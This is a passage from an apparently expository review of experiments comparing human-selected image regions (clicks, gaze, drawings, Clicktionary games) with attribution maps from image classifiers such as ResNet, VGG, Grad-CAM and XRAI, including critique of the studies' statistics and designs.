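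Zhang and colleagues also compared the orders photograph by photograph. One order "dominates" another on a photograph if workers needed fewer segments on average to recognise it. The counts for the human order against each network were:

| | Easy: human order better | Easy: network's order better | Difficult: human order better | Difficult: network's order better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 73 | 104 | 25 | 26 |
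| Inception | 101 | 81 | 25 | 31 |
| VGG | 109 | 72 | 18 | 42 |

ResNet's order did better than the human order on 130 photographs and worse on 98. If each order were equally likely to do better on any given photograph, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 25. ResNet's whole advantage came from easy photographs.

VGG had a clear lead on difficult photographs even though workers who saw its order needed the most segments on average. This is probably because the comparison and the averages treat unrecognised photographs differently. The averages seem to cover only photographs that workers recognised. The comparison between the human order and VGG's covers 60 difficult photographs, but workers recognised only 45 under the human order. At least 15 of the 60 therefore went unrecognised under that order, and most of those presumably count as wins for VGG.

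Leaving out failures favours an order under which workers gave up on hard photographs, because an order that eventually helps with those photographs adds successes that took many segments to its average. If each failure counts as 25 segments, the most that workers saw before the full reveal, the averages over all 300 photographs are 13.7 for ResNet, 14.6 for both the human order and Inception, and 15.8 for VGG. If each failure counts as all 50 segments, the averages are 19.9 for Inception, 20.2 for ResNet, 20.5 for VGG and 21.5 for the human order. The human order's advantage over Inception and VGG therefore depends on how one counts failures, whereas ResNet's order stays ahead of the human order in both calculations.

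### How much the orders differed on single photographs

The averages also conceal large differences in both directions. The study's second measure of dissonance, which it calls explicit dissonance, is the average gap between two orders in the number of segments needed:

$$\text{dissonance}(j,k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{|m_{i,j}-m_{i,k}|}{Z}$$

Here m with subscripts i and j is the median number of segments that workers needed to recognise photograph i under order j, and N is the number of photographs. Dividing by Z, the maximum number of segments, keeps the result between 0 and 1. The vertical bars denote the absolute value, so the result doesn't depend on which order was better. If Z is 25 and a photograph takes 4 segments under one order and 14 under the other, it contributes 0.4.

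The dissonance was 0.221 for ResNet, 0.209 for Inception and 0.207 for VGG. The paper does not say whether Z was 25 or 50, so a value of 0.221 could mean a typical gap of about 5.5 segments (if Z was 25) or 11 (if Z was 50). Either is much larger than ResNet's average lead of less than one segment on easy photographs. Workers often needed far fewer segments under ResNet's order and often far more, and these differences largely cancelled out in the average.

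ResNet had the highest dissonance in this sense, but its order was the most helpful early on, so high dissonance also doesn't show that a network chose badly.

### Robes, boathouses and coils

Zhang and colleagues looked at the photographs on which ResNet's order had done considerably better than the human order. They consistently found that people had marked the object itself, while the networks had also ranked parts of the surroundings highly. Their main example is the kimono photograph, in which Inception and ResNet ranked the women's faces highly but people did not. The researchers think the faces provide rich context for guessing the label. A few patches of patterned cloth could belong to a curtain or a cushion, but next to a face they are probably clothing.

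A photograph of a boathouse shows the opposite. People's first five segments mostly covered the building, while the networks tended to choose sky, river and grass. The researchers present this as a case where people chose the more telling segments, and note that the human choice does not depend on biases in the networks' training data. The networks may have learned to link boathouses with water, but a viewer who sees only river and grass could name many other things.

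Zhang and colleagues concluded that people cannot always pick useful features from the context. The two examples support a modest version of this. Context helps when it rules out other interpretations of the visible pieces, as a face does for patterned cloth, but it wastes a turn when it would fit almost any object.

But context can't be the whole reason for ResNet's success. Inception also ranked the women's faces highly, and over all photographs its top segments matched people's choices about as well as ResNet's. Yet workers recognised only 21 photographs from the first five segments in its order, compared with 62 for ResNet's. The researchers described the other two networks as favouring context too, but workers recognised objects more slowly with those networks' orders than with the human order. The researchers also looked for a pattern among photographs where ResNet had won, but did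 not report how often its order included context in the photographs where it lost.

Results for a photograph of a coil suggest another reason. Workers who saw its segments in ResNet's order needed a median of two to name it, while those who saw any of the other orders needed more than 20. Zhang and colleagues say that ResNet had selected the best feature for guessing the coil, and they relate the result to the psychologist Irving Biederman's theory of recognition by components, which holds that people recognise an object from an arrangement of a few simple parts. If that feature was part of the coil, ResNet's order did well here because it showed workers the most telling part of the object early, without help from context.

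The times are also hard to explain. On easy photographs, workers needed fewer segments under the human order than under Inception's or VGG's, but took longer. They spent about 12 seconds per segment under the human order, compared with 7 to 9 under the networks' orders. The researchers attributed the delay to missing context, which may have made workers think longer or type more wrong guesses at each new piece of the same object. But different people worked on each order, so the group that saw the human order may simply have been slower.

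### People who knew the answer and were not asked to help

The workers who produced the human order knew the label, and their instructions did not mention that someone else would later have to guess it. Once a person knows that a photograph shows a kimono, a patch of silk looks like an obvious clue, and it is hard to imagine how little someone could infer from the patch alone.

Zhang and colleagues chose this wording deliberately, to find out what people consider important for identifying an object without mixing in the separate aim of helping others. They also pointed out that nobody had trained the networks to help people guess from as few segments as possible. This makes the comparison fairer, but the study does not show that people are bad at choosing helpful segments, because the workers were not trying to do so. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that workers might choose differently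 if asked to help others, and called for experiments to test this.

There is some evidence that what the choosers know makes a difference. Müller and colleagues describe a pilot study in which Das and colleagues (2017) had people sharpen the relevant parts of a blurred picture to answer a question about it. Three versions of the task gave people different amounts of information. The resulting maps helped new participants most when the people making them knew the answer but saw only the blurred picture. These people had to find the places where the answer became visible, whereas the workers in the 2019 study could see everything from the start.

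Merging five workers' rankings into one may have pushed context further down the human order. If one worker ranks a face second and the other four click only on pieces of the robe, the robe segments get most of the weight and the face appears late. The best single worker's ranking might have been more useful than the merged one.

A good order for uncovering segments would also choose each one for what it adds to those already shown, not just for its individual importance. The fifth piece of a robe may be as typical of a kimono as the first, but it adds little once four are visible. The workers were not told to choose segments this way, and the SHAP ranking did not order them this way, so all four orders may have been well short of the best possible one.

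### Segments without a rank

The human and network rankings both placed any unscored segments last, in random order. If people had marked 18 of the 50 segments, those 18 would come first in the human order, and the next seven would be drawn at random from the other 32. An informative background segment that nobody had marked would then have about a one in five chance of appearing before the full reveal. This could have lowered the total for the human order, but it cannot explain why ResNet's order did better within the first five segments. The researchers noted that people's rankings may already have become noisy after the first few segments.

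Zhang and colleagues suggested that random endings might help to explain VGG's high total. They reasoned that SHAP had scored nearly all segments for VGG, so VGG's order would have stayed informative for longer than the other networks' orders. Their own table does not fit this explanation well. In easy photographs, every network had an average of 17.9 segments with a positive SHAP score, and people also marked an average of 17.9 segments. In difficult photographs, all four averages lie between 17.0 and 17.2.

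The two statements could both be true if VGG had many segments with negative scores, which can still be ranked. The last segments before the full reveal would then often have been ones that SHAP rated as evidence against the class, and it isn't clear why those would help anyone. The near-identical averages are also suspicious, because three different networks and a group of people are unlikely to arrive at the same number independently. The researchers may have cut the networks' lists to the length of the human ones, or the row may repeat the human figure for every network.

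The researchers offered two further explanations for VGG's total but tested neither. One is that VGG, which has very many parameters, memorises more patterns and so eventually provides segments that are good enough. The other is that VGG reveals the context first and the key parts of the object afterwards.

### The missing random order

The study did not include a condition in which segments appeared in random order, so it cannot show how much any of the four rankings helped. This is a serious gap because, in the first task, VGG's top segments matched people's choices hardly more often than random ones would have.

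A random order could plausibly produce results like VGG's. If people had marked 18 segments, the first ten in a random order would include fewer than four of them on average, so recognition would start slowly. After 25 segments, viewers would see about half of the object and half of the surroundings, scattered over the whole photograph, and people are good at filling in such gaps. After 25 segments in the human order, they would see all the marked segments but only seven others. VGG's order may therefore have enabled people to recognise the most photographs because it spread the visible segments widely, and not because VGG had learned anything useful to people.

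*Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods* (Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2021) did include this control. About 3,200 crowd workers tried to identify food and animals in gradually uncovered pictures. The software first showed the 5% of pixels ranked most important by one of four attribution methods applied to ResNet-50. It showed more if the worker gave a wrong answer or did not know. In another condition, the software uncovered pixels at random. Workers chose from a short list of names instead of typing their own.

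The researchers plotted accuracy against the share of the picture visible and used the area under the curve as the score, so an order that led to correct answers sooner scored higher. The random order scored 0.33 for food and 0.35 for animals. All four attribution methods scored higher, between 0.40 and 0.64 for food and between 0.59 and 0.75 for animals. This shows that attribution can help viewers more than chance does, but it doesn't establish the same for VGG in 2019. Pixels scattered at random are hard to make out, while each random segment would at least be a coherent patch of the photograph.

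### Statistics that do not fit four orders

Zhang and colleagues tested for differences between the orders with analyses of variance, which compare the variation between groups with the variation within them. Each test has two numbers called degrees of freedom. The first is the number of groups minus one, and the second is the number of observations minus the number of groups.

The paper reports degrees of freedom of 2 and 618 for easy photographs and 2 and 276 for difficult ones. These imply three groups in each test, with 621 and 279 observations. The total is 900, or three for each of the 300 photographs. Four orders would have given 3 as the first number and 1,200 observations. Yet the paper says that the tests covered all four orders, and the follow-up comparisons refer to the human order as well as the three networks.

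The numbers also imply that the tests included every photograph, recognised or not. If so, the researchers must have given the failures a value that they do not state, and the tests cannot have used the same data as the averages in the table. If the groups were equal, there were 207 easy and 93 difficult photographs, and workers recognised 62% of the difficult ones under VGG's order and 48% under the human order.

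Another problem with the results for time is that the overall test on easy photographs gave an F value of 4.48, which is too small to be compatible with the follow-up result that the human order differed from each network at p < .001. These may be errors in reporting rather than analysis, but they make the p-values unreliable as support for ResNet's small average lead. The number of photographs recognised within five segments is better evidence because it is a simple count with a large difference.

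The tests also seem to treat photographs as the only source of chance variation. Each worker saw only one order, so a group that happened to have quicker or more imaginative guessers would have made its order look better. Lu and colleagues, who randomly assigned combinations of picture and method to workers, found large differences in ability among them, but the ranking of the methods hardly changed with fewer workers per picture. With roughly 77 workers per order in the 2019 study, the groups were probably similar, but small differences between orders need more caution than the reported tests suggest.

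### How later papers summarise the result

Zhang and colleagues concluded that people are not consistently better than networks at selecting telling segments. Their data support this, since ResNet's order led to better early recognition than the human order, but they do not show that segments chosen by networks are generally more helpful.

Later papers differ in how accurately they report this. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, write that human-selected features were "not necessarily more helpful" to people than model-selected ones. That is accurate but omits that the three networks had very different results. *Perception of Visual Content* (2024) likewise reports that people are not always better at selecting features. It adds that people rely on context, which may affect the features they select. In the 2019 study, reliance on context was only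 a suspicion, and the workers' selections mostly left context out. The 2024 paper also dates the study to 2021, when a free copy appeared online.

Müller and colleagues make the strongest claim, writing that new participants "needed fewer XAI segments than human segments" to name the image (XAI is explainable artificial intelligence). This is true for ResNet, but participants needed more segments than with the human selections when the segments followed Inception's or VGG's order. Müller and colleagues also doubted that the result would hold for human selections that included more context. In their own experiments with such selections, people on average recognised scenes more easily from the parts that other people had chosen.

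## Recognising scenes from 5% of the image

Zhang and colleagues uncovered photographs piece by piece until someone could name the object. In a March 2024 journal article, Müller and colleagues instead blacked out all but 5% of each photograph and asked people whether the visible part matched a label. They compared four ways of choosing the 5%, two based on people and two on attribution methods. They then gave the same pictures to the network that the attribution methods were used to explain.

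The photographs came from Places365, which has about 1.8 million pictures in 365 scene classes. Müller and colleagues chose 60 of them, ten from each of six classes, to cover three ways people recognise a scene. People can identify a lighthouse or windmill scene from that one object. Offices and dining rooms both contain tables and chairs, so people must rely on which objects appear together. Deserts and wheat fields have no defining object, and people recognise them by their overall layout, colour and texture.

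Each photograph measured 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so the visible 5% had the area of a square about 229 pixels wide. Müller and colleagues call this part a segment. It may consist of several separate pieces and, unlike the segments of the 2019 study, is not a patch of similar pixels, so "fragment" is a clearer name.

### Four ways to choose the 5%

The human selections came from gaze recordings and drawings that Müller and colleagues had collected from 25 people for their earlier comparison with Grad-CAM. For the gaze fragments, the researchers used the recordings of deliberate gaze, not spontaneous gaze. They spread each fixation, weighted by its duration, over the surrounding two degrees of visual angle (58 pixels), with less weight further from the centre. They added up these weights across all participants and kept the 5% of the photograph with the highest total.

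For the drawing fragments, each pixel scored one point for every participant's polygon that contained it, and the 5% of pixels with the highest scores stayed visible. Many pixels had the same score, so the researchers smoothed the scores before selecting exactly 5%.

The researchers computed the attribution maps for a ResNet-152, a 152-layer convolutional network they had trained on Places365. For Grad-CAM, they enlarged the coarse map to the size of the photograph and kept the highest-scoring 5% of pixels. For XRAI, which scores whole regions, they first averaged each pixel's score with its neighbours' scores.

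Larger fragments would have been harder to compare, because fragments from people and networks become more alike as they grow, and because people had attended to little more than 5% of the picture in many photographs of objects. The gaze maps were large enough to produce 10% fragments for only 5 of the 20 object photographs, and the drawings for only 12.

The 5% was therefore a different share of the area people had selected in each type of scene. Müller and colleagues reported that, in these maps, deliberate gaze covered 9% of the average object photograph and the polygons together covered 14%. In indoor scenes, gaze covered 21% and the polygons 74%. A drawing fragment of an office thus shows the small area that most participants agreed on, although their polygons together covered most of the room.

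### Matching fragments to labels

In the first experiment, 24 new participants read a label such as "desert" for one second, then saw a fragment and pressed a key to indicate whether the two matched. Half of the labels were right. Each participant judged all 60 photographs four times, once per kind of fragment, in separate blocks whose order was different for every participant. They knew that the experiment was about explaining AI, but not that people had chosen some of the fragments.

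Participants made errors on 6.0% of trials with gaze fragments, 7.1% with drawings, 9.5% with Grad-CAM and 13.2% with XRAI. But Müller and colleagues realised that the wrong labels had made the task too easy. They had chosen these labels at random from the five other classes, so a participant who could not tell that a dark square was a computer monitor could still reject the label "desert". Participants nearly always noticed a wrong label, regardless of the kind of fragment.

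In the second experiment, a wrong label always named the other class of the same type. A fragment of a lighthouse could follow "windmill" but not "office". Another 24 people took part, with these results:

| Errors (%) | Gaze | Drawing | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 4.0 | 4.2 | 15.0 | 7.5 |
| Indoor scenes | 6.2 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 16.2 |
| Landscapes | 12.9 | 10.4 | 15.0 | 19.4 |
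| All photographs | 7.7 | 7.8 | 12.0 | 14.4 |

Guessing would have given an error rate of 50%, so people recognised most fragments of every kind. Across all photographs, they made significantly fewer errors with either human selection than with either attribution method.

The size of this advantage depended on the type of scene. For objects, participants got about 72 of 480 judgements wrong with Grad-CAM, compared with about 20 for each human selection, while XRAI was not significantly worse than either human selection. For indoor scenes, Grad-CAM did about as well as the human selections, and XRAI led to far more errors. For landscapes, XRAI was again worse than the human selections, and Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from any of the others.

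Response times followed much the same pattern, so participants did not simply trade accuracy for speed. For indoor scenes, they took 1.29 seconds on average with XRAI and about one second with the other fragments. For objects, they were fastest with drawings, at 0.83 seconds, and slowest with Grad-CAM, at 1.06 seconds.

### Why the two methods failed on different scenes

Müller and colleagues looked through the fragments for an explanation. Grad-CAM often highlighted the lower part of a lighthouse or windmill and its surroundings but left out the top, which distinguishes the two buildings. This may be partly because its maps are coarse. For an input of 224 by 224 pixels, the size used in training, the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-152 has only 7 by 7 cells, so 5% of the image covers about two and a half cells.

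XRAI tends to select uniform areas with clear edges. In offices and dining rooms, these were chair seats, table legs, windows and dark computer screens, which could belong to many kinds of room. Grad-CAM more often selected the dishes on a dining table. In wheat fields, XRAI sometimes selected a tree. The same tendency probably helped it with lighthouses and windmills, which stand out from their surroundings.

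Both methods explained the same decisions by the same network. If the researchers had used only Grad-CAM, they could have concluded that the network's important features identify a room as well as people's do. XRAI alone could have led them to the opposite conclusion. A reveal test with one attribution method therefore cannot show how useful a network's features are to people in general.

The experiments also show that the similarity between two selections poorly predicts how well each helps people recognise the image. Müller and colleagues had measured the overlap between maps of the same photographs with the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas and runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical areas. Drawings and Grad-CAM overlapped most for objects (0.53), less for indoor scenes (0.31) and least for landscapes (0.06). But people made significantly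 more errors with Grad-CAM than with drawings only for objects. Different patches of sand identify a desert about equally well, while a Grad-CAM fragment can share half its area with the drawing and still miss the top of the windmill.

### How people rated the fragments

In a third experiment, 32 people who had just finished one of the first two experiments saw every fragment next to its correct label. They rated how well each fragment depicted the label, from 1 (very poorly) to 10 (very well). The average ratings were 7.9 for gaze, 7.8 for drawings, 7.0 for Grad-CAM and 6.3 for XRAI.

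Within each scene type, the ratings largely agreed with the errors. For objects, drawings scored 9.7, gaze 9.4, XRAI 8.6 and Grad-CAM 6.7. For indoor scenes, Grad-CAM scored 7.2, gaze 7.0, drawings 6.8 and XRAI 4.5.

The ratings did not agree with the error rates across types of scene, so on their own they would have been misleading about which scenes people could recognise. People rated landscapes at least as highly as indoor scenes (6.7 and 6.4), although participants in the second experiment had made errors on 14.4% of landscapes and 9.4% of indoor scenes. Someone who already sees the word "desert" may find a patch of sand convincing without considering that it could be a wheat field.

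### The network's attempt at the same fragments

Müller and colleagues then gave the blacked-out photographs to the ResNet-152 itself. They recorded the probability it assigned to the correct class and its top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the correct class was among the five it rated most probable.

| | Drawing | XRAI | Gaze | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects: top-5 accuracy | 80% | 50% | 35% | 30% |
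| Objects: mean probability of the correct class | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Indoor scenes: top-5 accuracy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Landscapes: top-5 accuracy | 15% | 0% | 5% | 15% |

For objects, the network did best with parts that people had outlined, even though they knew nothing about how it worked. One possible reason is that the attribution methods overlooked parts to which the network responds strongly. But the network may not have used those parts when the whole photograph was visible, even if they are enough for recognition. For example, it might recognise a lighthouse mainly from the coast, and still be able to recognise it when only the tower is visible.

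Each percentage for objects is also based on only 20 photographs. Drawings succeeded on 16 and XRAI on 10, and the researchers reported no significance tests. If the two methods had been tested on independent sets of photographs, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

Müller and colleagues concluded that the two attribution methods affected people and the network in largely similar ways, since both did worse with Grad-CAM on objects and with XRAI on landscapes. The evidence is thin, because the network recognised only three landscape photographs with Grad-CAM and none with XRAI. On indoor scenes, where people had the most trouble with XRAI, it recognised none.

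People and the network also did different tasks. People in the second experiment only had to distinguish an office from a dining room, while the network had to choose among 365 classes. Its failure on indoor scenes therefore doesn't show that the fragments contained nothing it could use. Checking whether the network scored "office" or "dining room" higher would have matched the human task more closely.

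#### Gaze and drawings

People did about equally well with gaze and drawings, but the network did much worse with gaze. Müller and colleagues suspect this is because gaze fragments consist of scattered blobs with sharp edges. This explanation does not fit the results very well, since the blobs were most scattered in indoor scenes and landscapes, while the large gap between drawings and gaze appeared with objects. The edges may still have mattered, since black masks can change a network's output by themselves. The researchers proposed turning attribution maps into similar blobs and, as a separate test, darkening the less important areas gradually instead of blacking them out, but they did neither.

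#### Larger fragments

The researchers also enlarged the fragments in steps of 5%, up to half of the photograph. The network improved considerably on indoor scenes and landscapes, but it got worse on objects as drawing and XRAI fragments grew, perhaps because the added area contained less and less of the object.

For indoor scenes, XRAI overtook all the other selections at about 25% of the photograph. Above 30%, the network's top-5 accuracy on XRAI's selections reached 90%. XRAI's fragments had been the least helpful to people at 5%, but people did not see the larger fragments, so it remains open whether they too would have found XRAI more helpful at those sizes. A larger fragment could help by showing context, such as the desk around a dark square that is hard to identify by itself.

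### Whether human gaze helps networks

The poor results for gaze seem to contradict earlier work. In *Human Attention in Fine-grained Classification* (Rong, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a network learned more from the pixels that people had looked at than from those that attribution methods had ranked highest. The researchers used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Their 25 participants, who had no special knowledge of birds, first compared pictures of two similar species. They then saw a new photograph of one of the two for three seconds and had to say which species it was. Five people viewed each photograph while an eye tracker recorded their gaze.

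This procedure directed people's gaze to the features that distinguish similar birds. Rong and colleagues used the dataset's annotations to work out which of seven body parts differed most between the two species. Participants had looked longest at that part in 84% of the photographs.

The researchers then kept only the most important pixels of every photograph, trained a new ResNet-50 on the reduced photographs and tested it on others reduced in the same way. With 5% of the pixels, it reached 81% accuracy when gaze determined which pixels to keep and about 70% when an attribution method did. A ResNet-50 reached 85.6% with the full photographs. The advantage of gaze was largest for these small selections. Its average score over selections from 5% to 90% of the pixels was 0.716, compared with 0.706 for Grad-CAM, the best of the four attribution methods.

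Retraining avoids a problem that Müller and colleagues had, because the new network gets used to blacked-out pictures. But it shows how much information the selected pixels contain for a network trained on them, not whether the original network relied on them.

The position of the selected area may also have given a hint about the species, beyond what the visible pixels showed. Participants had just seen the two possible species, so they would look at the throat if the throats differed and at the wing if the wings did. A retrained network could then learn to use the position to narrow a bird down to a pair of species. Attribution maps could contain similar hints, since they came from a network that recognised most of the birds. The experiment cannot separate such hints from the information in the pixels.

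Gaze was less useful as an aid to ordinary training. Rong and colleagues cropped out the areas people had looked at and added them to the training pictures, which raised accuracy on complete photographs from 85.6% to 88.0%. Areas chosen by Grad-CAM or Integrated Gradients raised it to 87.7%, so nearly all of the gain came from training on close-ups rather than from using gaze to choose them.

A second design, which also gave the network a gaze map for every new photograph, reached 87.0%, compared with 85.0% for Grad-CAM maps. On 1,083 chest X-rays, combining the two designs raised accuracy from 71.0% to 75.4%. But a radiologist has to look at each new X-ray first, and their gaze may already reflect part of the diagnosis.

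#### Gaze maps as explanations

Müller and colleagues also cite evidence that gaze can be more faithful to a network than attribution maps are. The evidence comes from *Human Attention-Guided Explainable AI for Object Detection* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), where the network, YOLO-v5s, had the different task of finding and marking every vehicle in a driving scene. In the insertion test, gaze maps from people searching for vehicles raised the network's scores more than attribution maps did. In the deletion test, Liu and colleagues' own attribution method did better at first, but gaze did better by the end.

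The result does not hold for classification. The same team's longer paper, *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), also covers 144 ImageNet photographs and two classifiers, ResNet-50 and Xception. Here gaze maps were less faithful than maps from Grad-CAM and a variant of it. The gap was smaller when people explained why a picture belonged to its class than when they named it.

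Liu and colleagues suggest that classifiers use different features from people, while detectors use similar ones that existing attribution methods fail to capture. The claim about detectors is credible because Grad-CAM was made for classifiers and produces noisy maps for detectors. They also adjusted attribution maps to resemble human gaze, which made the maps more plausible for both kinds of model. On most tests, the adjustment also made the maps more faithful for detectors, but it usually made them less faithful for classifiers.

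For a classifier that is already trained, there is little evidence that gaze selects better features than attribution methods do. Gaze did worse than Grad-CAM in the ImageNet experiment, and the two performed almost equally in the experiment with lighthouses and windmills. The evidence in favour of human selections comes from the drawings in that experiment and from networks trained on the selected pixels.

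Researchers still use gaze as a standard for judging networks. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, used gaze data for the bird photographs, chest X-rays and pictures of faces to compare convolutional networks, vision transformers and Mamba, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They found that attribution maps for convolutional networks correlated well with gaze in general contexts. Maps for Mamba could cover almost the same area as gaze but have almost no correlation with it, because they distributed importance differently within that area.

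Stefani and colleagues used different attribution methods for each type of network. Since Grad-CAM and XRAI gave opposite results on one network, some of the differences between network types may come from the attribution methods.

### Why human selections did better than in 2019

The 2019 and 2024 results conflict less than they seem to, because in 2019 only ResNet's order beat the human order at early recognition. In 2024, neither attribution method led to significantly fewer errors than the human selections on any type of scene, for reasons that are still unclear.

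Müller and colleagues predicted an advantage for human selections because gaze and drawings included much of the context, whereas the workers in 2019 mostly clicked on the object. Their results support this only in part. XRAI's isolated chair seats and screens suggest that people need context to recognise a room. But for objects, Grad-CAM showed more of the surroundings and did worst. Most of the 2019 photographs also showed objects, so context is unlikely to be the main explanation.

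The attribution method is a stronger candidate. The 2024 data provide a direct test because the photographs and the network stayed the same while the method changed. Errors on objects rose from 7.5% with XRAI to 15.0% with Grad-CAM. Müller and colleagues did not include SHAP, the method used in the 2019 study, so they could not check whether it would have done better than the human selections on their photographs.

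The type of image clearly matters too, but it probably doesn't explain the difference from the 2019 results. Human selections had a clear advantage over Grad-CAM on objects but none on indoor scenes. If this pattern were general, human selections should have done especially well on the object photographs used in 2019.

Pooling may have made the human-selected fragments from 2024 easier to recognise. They show where the attention of 25 people overlapped most, while the 2019 order merged the rankings of only five workers. The 2024 researchers published their data, so others could build fragments from random groups of five participants and see how much the fragments change. Testing whether people find those fragments harder to recognise would take a new experiment.

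The effect of fixing the visible area is harder to assess. In the 2019 study, five of the 50 segments covered about 10% of an average photograph, twice as much as the fragments in the 2024 study, and ResNet's order was already well ahead of the human order at that point. A small visible area therefore does not always favour human selections. Neither study showed people the same selections under both procedures, so the effect of area cannot be separated from that of uncovering segments one by one.

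The task itself may explain more than any of these differences. Viewers in 2019 had to name the scene, so context could help by ruling out other possibilities. In 2024, the label had already ruled out most of them before the fragment appeared. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that people may have answered by elimination, and suggest showing the possible answers only after the picture. Their data cannot show whether human selections would keep their advantage if people had to name the scene themselves.

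The people who made the selections in 2024 also knew the six classes that viewers had to distinguish. Someone who knows that the alternative is a windmill has a reason to mark the top of a lighthouse. The network had learned to distinguish 365 classes, including home offices, and its attribution maps were not specific to the choice that viewers faced. Rong and colleagues' participants had a similar advantage because they knew the two candidate species. Researchers could make the comparison fairer by computing attribution maps for the difference between two class scores, such as lighthouse minus windmill.

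### Six classes and one network

With only two classes of each type, some results may be specific to the classes chosen. Lighthouses and windmills are both tall buildings that differ mainly at the top, which Grad-CAM tended to miss. Müller and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM might do better on objects whose parts are all equally informative, and that XRAI might do better on rooms with one characteristic object, such as a stove in a kitchen. XRAI's remaining disadvantage on objects came from two photographs.

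The significance tests for the human experiments account for chance variation between participants, but not between photographs. Other people would probably give similar answers to these 60 photographs, but the results might not hold for other photographs. Each participant also saw four versions of every photograph. The balanced order of blocks protects the overall comparison from practice effects, but practice may have affected some types of scene more than others, because the four fragments of a lighthouse looked much more alike than those of an office.

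One ResNet-152 produced all the attribution maps and was the only network to classify the fragments. The researchers expect another design to give different results and do not claim that theirs is typical.

The experiments had no condition in which people saw the whole photograph, so they do not show whether attribution maps help people in normal use. Müller and colleagues point out that the whole photograph would have been easier to recognise than any of the fragments. A random 5% of the image would have been a more informative condition for comparing the selections. For the desert, the drawings and Grad-CAM hardly overlapped and people did about equally well with both, so a random patch might have been just as good.

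## Features people choose for a partner: the Clicktionary and ClickMe games

The people who selected features in the 2019 and 2024 experiments had no reason to think about what a later viewer would need. Some researchers have given people a reason by making the selection a game in which one player uncovers parts of a picture until a partner can name what it shows.

These games are based on Peekaboom, which von Ahn, Liu and Blum published in 2006. One player, Boom, sees a picture and a word for something in it, such as "cow", and uncovers small areas of the picture. The other, Peek, starts with a blank screen and guesses the word. Both earn more points the sooner Peek guesses correctly. The uncovered areas make good data, according to *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016). They probably show the right thing, because Peek guessed the word from them, and they are probably distinctive, because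 players do better by revealing little. Lu and colleagues based their crowdsourced test on Peekaboom, with attribution methods in Boom's role.

### How Clicktionary works

Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues (2017), in *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?*, adapted Peekaboom to measure which parts of an object people need to see in order to name it. In their game, Clicktionary, a "teacher" sees a photograph of 300 by 300 pixels and a "student" sees a blank square of the same size. The teacher drags the mouse across the photograph to uncover patches on the student's screen, each 18 by 18 pixels, or about 0.4% of the photograph. The student types guesses until one is right. A general name is enough, such as "dog" for a border collie. The players swap roles after every round and play 110 rounds in about 20 minutes.

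A team's score is the number of patches it needs, and the game shows this score next to the average of the ten best teams. Wrong guesses carry no penalty, but skipping a photograph counts as 100 patches.

If teachers could place patches freely, they might arrange them in the shape of a shark, and the student could recognise the shape without using anything visible inside the patches. Several rules make this difficult:

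- After the first click, patches keep appearing under the cursor until the student names the object, so the teacher cannot stop to plan.
- The patches appear at random intervals of 50 to 300 milliseconds, so the teacher cannot control their speed or use pauses as a signal.
- Each patch must lie within the radius of the previous one, so the teacher cannot scatter patches across the picture.
- The players cannot send each other hints, which Peekaboom allowed.

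The student's screen also starts blank, whereas the experiments of Das and colleagues started with a blurred image. A blurred image might reveal the gist of the scene before the teacher uncovers anything.

A teacher could still trace an outline with a continuous trail, but this would use many patches. Under the same rules, showing context also takes many patches. If "radius" means half the width of a patch, moving from a robe to a face 90 pixels away takes about ten patches, all of which count against the team. A teacher who thinks the face would help may still leave it out for this reason. Clicktionary therefore measures which features people choose when they have to start in one place and stay close to it.

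### Agreement between players

In the first experiment, 46 people played with 100 ImageNet photographs from ten classes, including school buses and bald eagles. In the second, 14 people played with 100 photographs from classes that were especially hard for the network VGG16 to classify, including sunglasses and night snakes. Both experiments also included the same ten pictures from an earlier study. Linsley and colleagues made a map of each photograph by averaging the number of patches that the pairs placed on each pixel.

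To measure agreement, the researchers split the players into two random groups, correlated the pixel rankings in the two groups' maps, and repeated this 1,000 times. The average correlation was 0.88 in the first experiment and 0.79 in the second. Two individual players would agree less, because group averages smooth out individual differences. Pixels that hardly anyone uncovered also raise the correlation, since both groups rank them at the bottom.

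On the ten shared pictures, the maps from the two experiments correlated at only 0.55. The small size of the second group cannot fully explain the drop, because maps from halves of that group correlated at 0.79. The ten pictures may have left more room for disagreement. Players may also have adapted to the other pictures in their game. With 100 photographs from ten classes, a student could soon learn which answers to expect, and might then answer "school bus" after seeing only a patch of yellow paint.

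#### Efficient and inefficient pairs

Linsley and colleagues also split the pairs at the median number of patches needed. Efficient pairs, which needed fewer patches, agreed more with each other than inefficient pairs did. The correlations were 0.94 for efficient pairs and 0.89 for inefficient pairs in the first experiment, and 0.92 and 0.84 in the second. The efficient pairs' maps also had sharper peaks. Teachers in these pairs therefore concentrated on the same few spots, while teachers in inefficient pairs uncovered a wider and more varied area.

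This suggests that some people's selections are considerably more useful than others', and that averaging over everyone blurs the best ones. The merged ranking in the 2019 study may have had the same problem. However, the split does not show that efficient teachers chose better, because slow students could also produce a flatter map. Patches kept appearing until the student answered, so a slow student forced even a good teacher to move on to less important parts. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by showing each teacher's first few patches to new students.

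In both experiments, each subgroup agreed more closely than all the players together. This is puzzling because averages over fewer people are normally noisier, and the paper does not explain it.

### Comparison with VGG16 and with what draws the eye

Linsley and colleagues compared the players' maps with three kinds of attribution map for VGG16, a 16-layer relative of the VGG19 in the 2019 study. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the class score back through the layers and divides it among the pixels. Sensitivity analysis measures how the score responds to local changes in the image. Class activation mapping, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, requires replacing the network's last layers and training their replacements. The researchers trained these on 150,000 images and kept the version whose maps best matched the players'.

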